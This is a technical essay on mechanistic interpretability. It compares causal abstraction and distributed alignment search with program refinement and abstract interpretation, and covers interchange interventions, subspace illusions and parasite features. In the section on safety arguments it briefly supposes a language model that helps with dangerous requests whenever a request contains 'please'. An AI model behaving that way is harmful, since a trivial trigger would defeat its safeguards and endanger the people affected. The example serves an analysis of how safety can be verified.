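No formula that computes the algorithm's output from the inputs and *B* can match the network on every intervention. The sources (5, 2) and (4, 3) both make *B* equal to 1, but with the base (1, 3), the network outputs 3.5 for the first source and 2.5 for the second. The formula would use the same inputs and the same value of *B* in both cases, so it would give the same output.

Under this alignment, the algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the network, although Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present it as one. The swap fixes the inputs at 1, 3 and the pair *y*₁, *y*₂ at 3, 0, and leaves *y*₃ and the output open. The network settings that agree with it map to exactly the algorithm's settings with inputs 1, 3 and *B* = 1. The derived intervention map therefore translates the swap as fixing those values, so the equation has to hold for the swap. It fails because 3.5 is not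 1. The algorithm is an exact transformation if we allow only interventions on the inputs. The same paper leaves to future work when dropping and merging variables produces an abstraction.

The swap does not affect the refinement proof because the network never reaches the resulting state on its own. In every reachable state *y*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is 0 for inputs 1, 3, but the swapped state has *y*₁ = 3. The hidden values 3, 0, 4 do occur normally for the input 3.5, 0.5, where the correct answer is 3.5. The algorithm and the network disagree after the swap because the algorithm uses the original inputs again in its last step, while the network uses only the hidden layer.

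### Repairing the match

The algorithm matches the network if its intermediate variable is the signed difference *D* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and its output is ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + |*D*|). We read *D* from the network as *y*₁ − *y*₂. In the example, the swap sets *D* to 3, and the algorithm outputs ½(1 + 3 + 3) = 3.5, as the network does.

This works for every base and source, because any input makes at least one of *y*₁ and *y*₂ equal 0. Then *y*₁ + *y*₂ equals |*y*₁ − *y*₂|, and both levels compute the same sum. It can fail if we set the activations to other values. If we set both to 2 with inputs 1, 3, then *D* is 0 and the algorithm outputs 2, but the network outputs 4. No input produces the pair 2, 2, so the map induced from inputs is undefined there, and the failure doesn't count against a claim about swaps. Reading the distance as *y*₁ + *y*₂ instead of *D* would give the right output here too.

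Rubenstein and colleagues give a reason to want agreement under interventions. If the diagram commutes, we can treat the high-level variables as causes and not only as functions of the underlying variables. They argue that statements such as "raising temperature increases pressure" are meaningful only in that case. By this standard, *B* is a correct readout of the hidden layer but not a cause of the output. If someone copied in a pair that reads as *B* = 1 to make the network return its first number, it would return 3.5.

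### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977, is program analysts' theory of simplified descriptions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say it can be understood as a special case of constructive causal abstraction in which the models have no loops and each high-level variable corresponds to a single low-level variable.

An abstract interpreter runs a program on descriptions of values in place of the values themselves. A simple sign analysis, for example, has only four descriptions: "zero", "at most zero", "at least zero" and "unknown". Write α for the function that gives the most precise description of a set of values, *f* for an operation in the program, and *f*♯ for the matching operation on descriptions. The analysis is sound if, for every set *S* of values,

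α(*f*(*S*)) ≤ *f*♯(α(*S*)),

where ≤ means that the description on the left is at least as precise as the one on the right. The description on the right then covers every value the operation can produce, and it may cover others. The analysis is complete if the two sides are always equal.

An example from *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* shows the difference. The sum of −1 and 1 is 0, so its exact description is "zero". But the analysis records only that one number is at most zero and the other at least zero, so its result has to be "unknown". Addition is therefore sound but incomplete. Squaring is complete because the analysis's result matches the exact description. Both are "zero" if a set contains only 0, and "at least zero" if it contains any other number.

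An exact transformation requires equality, so the remark by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues applies to complete analyses but not to those that are only sound, which make up most of the field. Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) explain in *Elusive but Coverable* that soundness holds by construction, while completeness is a rare, ideal case. They prove that unless an abstraction keeps all information or none, no algorithm can list exactly the programs for which it is complete, even for one fixed set of inputs.

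The network for the larger number also illustrates this. Suppose both inputs lie between 1 and 3, and we track only the lowest and highest possible value of each activation. Then *y*₁ and *y*₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and *y*₃ lies between 2 and 6, which gives an output range of 1 to 5, while the true range is 1 to 3. The analysis loses precision because it does not account for the fact that *y*₁ and *y*₂ cannot both be positive, or that *y*₃ reaches 6 only when both are 0.

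More precise methods bound each activation with linear functions of the inputs. The tightest method that treats each ReLU separately lowers the upper bound from 5 to 4, which is still too high. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that no finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers lets this method find the exact range for every choice of input ranges. They find this surprising because, when a function only rises with its inputs, evaluating it at the two extreme corners gives the exact range. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, extend the result to methods that treat several neurons together.

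Such an analysis is useful despite its errors because it can raise false alarms but can't miss a real violation. For example, the range from 1 to 5 proves that the output never exceeds 5, but if the requirement is that it never exceed 4, the analysis raises a false alarm. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that a complete analysis also avoids false alarms for properties that its descriptions can express.

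Refinement is one-sided, since the specification must allow everything the implementation does but may also allow more. An algorithm that agrees with a network on most interventions gives no such guarantee, because where they disagree, the network may do something that the algorithm never does.

### The map back to concrete states

Abstract interpretation also has a function called concretization, which maps each description to the set of all values it covers. For example, it maps "at most zero" to the set that contains 0 and all negative numbers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, point out that causal abstraction has a map that corresponds to α but none that corresponds to concretization. This matters if one wants to compute a value with the algorithm, put it into the network and let the network finish the run, which is part of how they test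 an interpretation.

They attribute one answer, using the inverse of the abstraction map, to Geiger and colleagues. They object that many activations may map to the same high-level value, in which case the inverse gives a set and one has to run the rest of the network on the whole set at once. This may not be feasible in practice.

In the network for the larger number, the value *B* = 1 corresponds to every pair (*a*, 0) with *a* ≥ 0. Running the last layer on all these pairs with the inputs (1, 3) gives every number from 2 upwards rather than a single result. Choosing one pair to represent *B* = 1 doesn't work either, because the input (5, 2) needs *a* = 3 and the input (4, 3) needs *a* = 1. The signed difference *D* does not have this problem. For example, (3, 0) is the only pair with *D* = 3 that inputs can produce.

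Interchange interventions don't need a map back because they use activations from a real run. To set *B* to 1, one picks a source for which *B* is 1 and copies its activations. This amounts to choosing one member of the set, and the result can depend on which source one picks, as it did with 5, 2 and 4, 3.

A refinement proof, like Hoare's method, doesn't need a map back because nobody has to put the implementation into a chosen state.

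### Requirements and hypotheses

A specification is a requirement. If a program doesn't meet it, the programmer normally has to change the program. A high-level model is a hypothesis about an existing network, so if the two disagree, the researcher changes the model.

The looseness that makes a specification useful can therefore make it a poor hypothesis. A user may need to know only that the output is at least as large as both inputs, which leaves programmers free to choose how to meet that requirement. But the same statement gives almost no information about how a particular network works.

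Proving that a network runs an algorithm does not show that the network is safe unless the algorithm is safe. Suppose a language model helps with a dangerous request whenever the request contains the word "please". An algorithm that looks for the word and helps if it finds it could be an exact abstraction of the model under every intervention, and the model would still be dangerous.

A safety argument therefore also needs a proof that the algorithm meets a requirement. The inspector in the earlier example had one, because the developer proved that the ten-line algorithm never agrees to help with a dangerous request. If the developer could also prove that the model and the algorithm make the same decision on every input, then the model would never agree either. This equality would also preserve the secrecy properties that refinement can lose, as long as an observer sees only the mapped outputs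 and not, for example, the exact scores behind them.

This argument uses only agreement on ordinary inputs. If someone has proved that agreement for all inputs, agreement under interventions adds nothing to the conclusion about the model's outputs, but it does support conclusions about other things, such as what would happen if the developer changed one of the model's internal variables.

### Bisimulation with interventions

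Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025), in *Causality and Decision-making*, combine the two kinds of matching by adding interventions to bisimulation, a relation between the states of two systems in which each can match every step of the other. Their systems consist of components, each with a current behaviour and a rule for choosing the next one. The rule may depend on the behaviours of certain other components. An intervention permanently replaces the rules of some components, so fixing a component at one value is a special case.

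Two systems, each in a given state, are bisimilar under intervention if:

- the same basic facts are true in both states
- whenever either system can take a step, the other can take a step that leads to a bisimilar state
- for every intervention on either system, there is an intervention on the other after which the two are again bisimilar under intervention.

As an example, Chakraborty and colleagues ask which interventions would remove an error that a web service's front page shows after a database fault. Forcing the database to report success removes the error, as does making the front page serve saved copies, but letting the profile service return old data does not. They define a logic that can express claims such as "there is an intervention after which no error follows", and prove that systems bisimilar under intervention satisfy the same formulas. The converse holds for systems with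 finitely many components and behaviours if the logic omits an operator that splits a system into parts.

The third condition is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't fix in advance which intervention matches which. Suppose two systems have the same components, the same current behaviours and the same lines of influence. Any intervention on the first can then be matched trivially by replacing all the second system's rules with those the first now has. For such systems, the condition adds nothing to ordinary bisimulation. Beckers and Halpern objected to freely chosen intervention maps for a similar reason, and deriving the intervention map from the state map avoids the problem.

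*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) does fix the translation in advance. It studies agents that plan at an abstract level and act at a detailed one. Its refinement mapping translates each abstract action into a program of detailed actions, and each abstract fact into a condition on the detailed state. The mapping for actions therefore runs from abstract to concrete, the direction that Palumbo and colleagues find missing in causal abstraction.

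Unlike an intervention, an action is a move within the model itself, and the agent may not control its result. In an example from Banihashemi and colleagues, a driver has to reach a destination, but any stretch of road may cause a flat tyre and only some places have a spare. The driver chooses where to go, and the environment determines whether a tyre goes flat. Banihashemi and colleagues separate the agent's choices from the environment's at both levels and require a bisimulation between the levels. They prove that if the agent has an abstract strategy that reaches the goal whatever the environment does, then some detailed version of that strategy does too, provided that the agent can always complete each abstract action at the detailed level.

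## Abstraction functions written by programmers and alignment maps learned from data

A programmer who decides to store a set in an array already knows how to read the array as a set, so they only have to write down the abstraction function. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network stores a concept, so researchers have to learn the map from data. The main method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

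### Why the coordinates have to rotate

Earlier methods gave each high-level variable its own group of neurons. This fails if a network spreads a concept over neurons that also carry other concepts. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons,

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

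and answers True if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. Only the input 1, 1 gives a large enough sum (1.88), so the network is always right.

The proposed algorithm copies the first input to a variable *V*₁ and the second to *V*₂, then returns True if both are 1. Suppose we assign *h*₁ to *V*₁ and *h*₂ to *V*₂. With the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1), swapping *V*₁ makes the algorithm return True. In the network, *h*₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 and *h*₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs False. The network matches the algorithm on the other 15 swaps of *V*₁, which gives this wrong alignment an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 94%.

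Rotating the hidden layer back by 20° gives two coordinates equal to *x*₁ and *x*₂. If we swap the first coordinate and then undo the rotation, *h*₁ becomes 0.60, *h*₂ becomes 1.28, and the network outputs True. Every swap now succeeds because replacing the first coordinate has the same effect as replacing the first input.

### How the search works

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, and a layer may have thousands of neurons. DAS learns the rotation as follows:

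1. Choose a layer of the trained network and a number of coordinates for each high-level variable.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activations without changing lengths or angles.
3. Pick a base and a source, and perform the swap on the algorithm to get a target output.
4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both sets of activations. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation and let the network finish.
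5. Adjust the matrix slightly so that the network gives the target output a higher probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After many repetitions of steps 3 to 5, fix the matrix and measure IIA on swaps that played no part in the training.

The swap in step 4 has a compact formula. Let *R* be the matrix whose rows are the directions assigned to the variable. The new activations are

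*h*(base) + *R*ᵀ(*R* *h*(source) − *R* *h*(base)).

The part in brackets is the difference between source and base along those directions. Multiplying it by *R*ᵀ turns it back into a change in the neurons, and everything in the other directions still comes from the base.

### Results on small networks and on Alpaca

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the hierarchical equality puzzle, with random lists of numbers in place of shapes. The network solved the puzzle perfectly, even for lists absent from its training data. With 16 neurons per layer and 8 coordinates for each of the two equality variables, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. A brute-force search over alignments with whole neurons reached at most 60%, and the whole-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. In the third layer, DAS scored no better than chance. These scores are the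 best of three runs and come from the training swaps, although Geiger and colleagues also generated 19,200 test swaps.

They also tried an algorithm that stores the first object and leaves all comparisons to the last step. It solves the puzzle too, but its interchange intervention accuracy never exceeded 55%.

Training a second rotation inside the first can test what a variable's coordinates contain. For the variable "the first two objects are equal", the second rotation could not recover the first object, with an IIA of about 51%, so the network seems to store the relation without the objects. The same test gave a different result for a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates for the relation between the two words with an IIA of 100%. But the second rotation split these coordinates into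 one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%, so they stored the two words rather than the relation itself.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They told Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts, which it got right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

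| What the algorithm computes first | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 70% |
| The interval between the bounds, as a single value | 72% |

Random rotations score about 50% for the first two algorithms and 60% for the others, so the gap in favour of the first two is larger after subtracting these baselines.

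The learned alignments also worked in new conditions. An alignment that Wu and colleagues trained with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49 had an IIA of 94%, and 95% when they changed the bounds to 2.51 and 5.51. For the algorithm with both comparisons, IIA fell only to 83% when they put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". As a control, they ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. The search reached an IIA of up to 69%, about what one gets by always giving the most frequent answer, but this fell to 0% in the new conditions.

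### Language-model benchmarks in 2025

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that researchers can use as a common test for alignment maps. In its track for locating causal variables, participants submit a location in a language model and a map, and the organizers measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on a private test set.

DAS performed best overall among the methods Mueller and colleagues tried, but its performance depended heavily on the variable. For multiple-choice questions, their algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. In Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), DAS located the position variable with an average IIA of 77% across layers and 91% in the best layer. For two-digit addition, they looked for a variable that stores whether to carry a one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, swapping this variable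 removes the carry, so the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The average IIA was 54% in Llama 3.1. In the smaller Gemma 2 it was 31%, which they considered chance level, and a method that selects whole neurons did slightly better. They suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) automate the choice of which tokens (words or pieces of words) to intervene on, which DAS leaves to the researcher. A second network takes a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and picks both the tokens and the directions. The researchers tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark that rewards changing one attribute of a thing without changing the others. If an intervention replaces Vienna's country with the one from a sentence about Paris, the model should place Vienna in France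 but still give the right answer about its language. On Llama 3, HyperDAS scored 84.7, against 76.0 for the best earlier version of DAS, but needed about 2.4 times as much computation.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. One team added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. In Llama 3.1, this raised average IIA from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. For the carry variable, the average was 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues call for more controls, because a flexible enough map may find variables that the model doesn't have.

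### The subspace illusion

Ordinary rotations can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network that returns its input. For the input *x*, its three hidden neurons contain *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

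Swapping the third neuron changes the output to the source's input, and so does swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons. With the base 1 and the source 5, the second swap changes the hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In general, the second neuron becomes half the difference between source and base, so the output is always the source's input. This difference comes from the first neuron, and the swap moves part of it into the second, which never varies in normal runs. Both directions have an IIA of 100%, even though deleting the first two neurons would not change any output.

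Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". They used DAS to find a single direction that stores which of the two names comes first. They searched a block in which 3,072 activations feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on anything later. Earlier research had found that this block contributes little to the task. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

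| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A drop of more than 100% means the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. Swapping one direction in the block had a large effect, although swapping the whole block had almost none. Most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the swap activated a normally dormant path. They accept the direction in the residual stream as genuine.

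Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would reject even the third neuron of the small network, because by their calculation the swap from 1 to 5 then gives only 1.8. This result depends on scaling. Removing the disconnected part leaves a vector shorter than 1, and they use it at that length, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap with vectors of length 1. With a vector of length 1, the output is 5 and the third neuron passes. The halfway direction also passes, because both directions leave the same remainder. The test therefore can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, which supports the reply's wider point. Makelov and colleagues also note that the distinction is artificial here, since a rotation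 of the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions.

Wu and colleagues reply that changing 4.2% of GPT-2's answers amounts to finding nothing, when the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so a part that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

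The small network proves that a perfect IIA need not identify the route by which a network normally produces its output. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker, because the suspect direction has a low IIA and the one with a high IIA seems genuine. The reply establishes that a disconnected part does not prove an error, since activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues consider both directions in the small network true descriptions of it, in the way that *x* − *x* + *x* copies *x* twice. That view is reasonable if one only wants to predict the results of swaps, but the halfway direction would mislead someone who wants to know what the network relies on when nobody intervenes.

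### The two kinds of map compared

| | Hoare's abstraction function | Alignment map from DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | The programmer | An optimizer, given a network and a proposed algorithm |
| When it becomes fixed | Before the final proof | Before scoring on held-out swaps |
| Where it has to work | On all values that satisfy the invariant | On the sampled swaps |
| What has to match | The stored data after each operation | The final output |
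| Criterion for success | A theorem | IIA, which the training also tries to raise |

Learning a map from data does not in itself make it less trustworthy. In CompCert, unverified code assigns values to registers and a verified checker examines the result. Gradient descent could similarly produce a refinement mapping, because the proof doesn't depend on how the mapping was found. Programmers also revise an abstraction function until the proof succeeds. They are using the same criterion to find the map and to judge it, which is harmless because the proof covers every case.

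With DAS, testing on held-out swaps shows whether the rotation merely fits the training swaps, but it can't expose the halfway direction, which succeeds on every possible swap. Detecting that kind of error requires other evidence, such as the effect of deleting the neurons.

Researchers may also choose among alignment maps using the same scores they report. In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues report the best IIA over many layers and positions and three random starts. MIB limits this by requiring participants to upload their maps before anyone scores them on its private test set.

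Nothing in DAS corresponds to the representation invariant. DAS can rotate any activations, but nobody states which ones are legitimate or proves that the network produces only those. Mueller and colleagues also discard every example in which the model gets the base or source input wrong. This makes sense for locating a variable, but a correctness proof has to cover those inputs too. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the best IIA for the algorithm with both comparisons was 71%, compared with 88% on questions it got right.

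Unlike Hoare's function, DAS gives no rule for reading a variable's coordinates as True or False, and its training compares only outputs. BERT's coordinates could therefore score 100% as a representation of a relation between two words while containing the words themselves. This is acceptable by Hoare's standards, because a pair of words can represent a relation just as an array can represent a set, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had already compared the words.

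HyperDAS departs further from a single function on states. For three-token city names, its best version nearly always reads the attribute from the last token of the source's city but usually writes it into the second-last token of the base's. An abstraction function, by contrast, reads the same data that the program's operations change. When Sun and colleagues made the second network treat base and source alike, the score fell to 76.9, barely above the older method's. They also had to hide part of the base sentence from that network. Otherwise it could have learned to intervene effectively only when the sentence asked about the target attribute, and so scored well without locating the attribute.

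## What the existence of a map shows

The halfway direction in Makelov and colleagues' small network passes every swap, even though the network never uses it in normal runs. A rotation produced that result, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, and rotations are a small family of these. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with any invertible map allowed, and under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

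### How a map can fit any algorithm

For example, the earlier network for the logical AND of two inputs adds its two hidden activations and outputs True if the sum is more than 1.8. The sum is 0 for the input (0, 0), 0.60 for (0, 1), 1.28 for (1, 0) and 1.88 for (1, 1).

A roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes a variable *V*, which is 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. It then answers True if the first input is 1 and *V* is 0. The algorithm is always correct, but the network only adds weighted inputs and has no obvious counterpart to *V*.

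No rotation makes every swap of *V* succeed. Let the base be 1, 0. The sources 0, 0 and 1, 1 both set *V* to 0, so the output should become True, and each swap has to raise the sum by more than 0.52. The source 0, 0 changes only the first input, and 1, 1 changes only the second. The source 0, 1 makes both changes. With a rotation, or any other linear map, the effects of the two changes add up, so this swap raises the sum by more than 1.04 and the network outputs True. But the algorithm outputs False because 0 and 1 differ.

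An unrestricted map avoids this difficulty. We number the four inputs from 1 to 4 and use a map that turns the hidden activations for input *k* into the new coordinates (*k*, *k*). The first coordinate represents *V*, with 1 and 4 meaning "equal" and 2 and 3 meaning "different". A swap with source *s* and base *b* gives the coordinates (*s*, *b*). When *s* and *b* differ, no input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations the map turns it back into. The algorithm outputs True for three of the twelve such pairs and False for the other nine, so we pick three unused points with a sum above 1.8 and nine with a lower sum.

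Every swap now succeeds, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. The algorithm that copies both inputs gets the same score with the 20° rotation, but we built this map by looking up the right answers in the algorithm and writing them into it.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It covers interventions that use values from actual runs, including runs that already contain swaps. It makes five assumptions:

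- **The inputs are countable**, meaning that one could list them as a first, a second and so on. Texts and digital images satisfy this. There are then enough real numbers to give every state its own label in each coordinate, and every swapped combination its own activations.
- **Every layer is injective**, so different inputs always produce different activations. Otherwise the map could not tell which input a state came from. ReLUs can lose information, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy this condition when their weights are random.
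- **Every output is reachable from every layer.** For each possible output, some activations must make it the clear winner, because the map sends swapped combinations there. Some language models may have words that they can never output, but this seems to be rare in practice.
- **The network has room for the algorithm.** It needs a neuron for each variable, in an order that fits the order of the algorithm's computation, and a spare neuron in every layer. In the example, the spare coordinate keeps track of the base.
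- **The network solves the task.** When there is no swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the network has to give the right answer by itself.

Only the last assumption requires any agreement between the network and the algorithm, and it concerns nothing but their outputs.

### Learning such maps in practice

The theorem doesn't show that anyone can find these maps, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. They replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) with a RevNet, an invertible neural network whose size they could vary.

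The first experiment used the hierarchical equality puzzle and a trained three-layer network that solved it almost perfectly. With rotations, IIA for the two equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Where the network appeared to store these variables therefore depended on the choice of map. Even in networks with random weights, the largest RevNets reached an IIA of more than 80%.

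The search failed for the algorithm that stores the first object, where IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their RevNet was too small, because other tests indicated that the hidden layers contain the first object.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like those in the GPT-2 experiment, where one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, and it outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. But with a RevNet, the algorithm fitted models of every size. The fit was perfect when their weights were random, and somewhat worse for the two smallest models after training.

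The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA before and throughout training. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly tracking the model's accuracy. The simplest map that works therefore seems to be informative about the model, even when a high IIA alone is not. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but write that they cannot justify it formally.

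The construction suggests why a model that can't do the task scores 100%. A swap between two different inputs can create coordinates that no normal run produces, and the map then determines the output. The network's own answers matter only when the swap changes nothing. With a flexible enough map, a high IIA on swaps is therefore not even evidence that the network gives the right outputs.

### Two existence theorems

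Abadi and Lamport's completeness theorem similarly guarantees a refinement mapping once one adds history and prophecy variables. In both theorems, matching outward behaviour guarantees that a map exists, given some side conditions and enough freedom in constructing it.

The proofs are also alike. Abadi and Lamport's history variable records the whole past, and their mapping takes the hidden state from a run of the specification that fits this record. In the proof for networks, each new coordinate identifies the whole state of a layer, and the map finds the value of a high-level variable by working out what the algorithm would have computed. Either way, the map contains a run of the upper-level system. This parallel is an inference from the two proofs, and the theorems differ in important ways:

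| | Refinement mappings | Alignment maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement assumed | The specification allows all visible behaviour of the implementation | Network and algorithm give the same output for every input |
| Source of freedom | Added variables that leave visible behaviour unchanged | Any invertible map on each layer |
| What has to match | Steps that the implementation takes by itself | Results of interventions |
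| Purpose of the side conditions | To handle infinite behaviours and hidden choices | To keep information about the input and leave room for the algorithm |

Unlike an added variable, an alignment map affects what the system does during the test, because it helps determine which activations a swap produces. The map can therefore create the effects that the test is meant to detect.

The converse holds for alignment maps, as it does for refinement mappings. If an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network, the two have the same outputs, because exact abstraction also covers runs without internal interventions. Under the side conditions, then, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network under some invertible map if and only if their outputs agree.

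The existence of a refinement mapping shows that a program's outward behavior agrees with its specification, which is all a correctness proof needs to establish. An interpretation of a neural network should also identify which of the many algorithms with the same outputs the network uses. The existence of an unrestricted map can't help with this, because such a map exists for all of them.

Neither proof constructs a map that people would want to use. That is less of a problem for program verification, because a refinement mapping proves correctness even if it is clumsy, whereas a clumsy alignment map can misrepresent the network.

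### Restricting the map

The most direct remedy is to allow only simple maps. The theorem doesn't hold for linear maps, as the AND network shows. But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store concepts linearly, which may not always be true. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Geiger and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on computational explanation, describe the same finding as a linear feature with several dimensions. They knew of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though they cite small networks trained to repeat sequences that store information this way.

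Without assuming linearity, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no principle for doing so. They had the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the property on its own. Researchers proposed several ways to correct for this but never settled on one.

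Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that correctly continues "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. A swap along the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb can make the model continue "the man" with "are" when the source sentence is about a woman. The model therefore wrongly appears to choose the verb's number by gender.

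This resembles the halfway direction in Makelov and colleagues' network, except that the direction that changed the output there was dormant, while the one that controls the verb here is in normal use. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce such a feature if one direction separates two classes of input, another controls the output, and the classes are far enough apart and not too spread out. A rotation can also produce one, under stricter conditions.

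They also found parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the subject's gender came to control the verb's number. In Llama 3.1, the map seemed to locate the carry variable for addition, which rotations alone had failed to isolate.

Deleting the two coordinates only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that the second result was not a discovery. Sutter and colleagues then moved activations within the plane of the two coordinates. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. When they repeated this for genuine agreement between subject and verb, the two directions were not perpendicular, and each class of sentences lay in the region that produced the matching verb.

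The deletion test is not conclusive, because models can compensate for missing parts. A parasite feature also doesn't show that the real one is absent, since Llama may still store the carry in some other way.

### Prediction as a test

A map that works like a lookup table should fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low. But their nearly perfect scores for random models also came from held-out examples, so an ordinary split between training and test data didn't expose the problem.

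Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction along similar lines and place the theorem in an old philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that physical systems trivially implement computations if implementation is defined loosely enough. David Chalmers replied that a system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues consider the theorem an even stronger triviality argument, because it applies to definitions that include this causal requirement.

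They accept its conclusion that each of these networks implements each of these algorithms in a minimal sense, and that the map could in principle be used to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains something.

A circuit for the pairs puzzle illustrates this. One gate, D₁, tests whether the first two inputs are equal. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No gate compares only the last two inputs, but one can still read off whether they are equal, because they are equal exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value. Intervening in these terms is awkward, because making the first pair count as equal requires both fixing D₁ at 1 and replacing D₂'s function with a comparison of the last two inputs. Many people would deny that this circuit solves the puzzle by making two comparisons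 and then comparing the results.

Geiger and colleagues attribute this intuition to our expectation that a good explanation will predict what a system does in new situations. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair, they should also solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An algorithm supports such predictions only if it describes parts that the system uses to handle new inputs.

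This works well against maps that act like lookup tables, but less well against parasite features, which also passed tests on held-out sentences.

### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that one part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also fit the same network, and one algorithm could fit different subspaces of that network.

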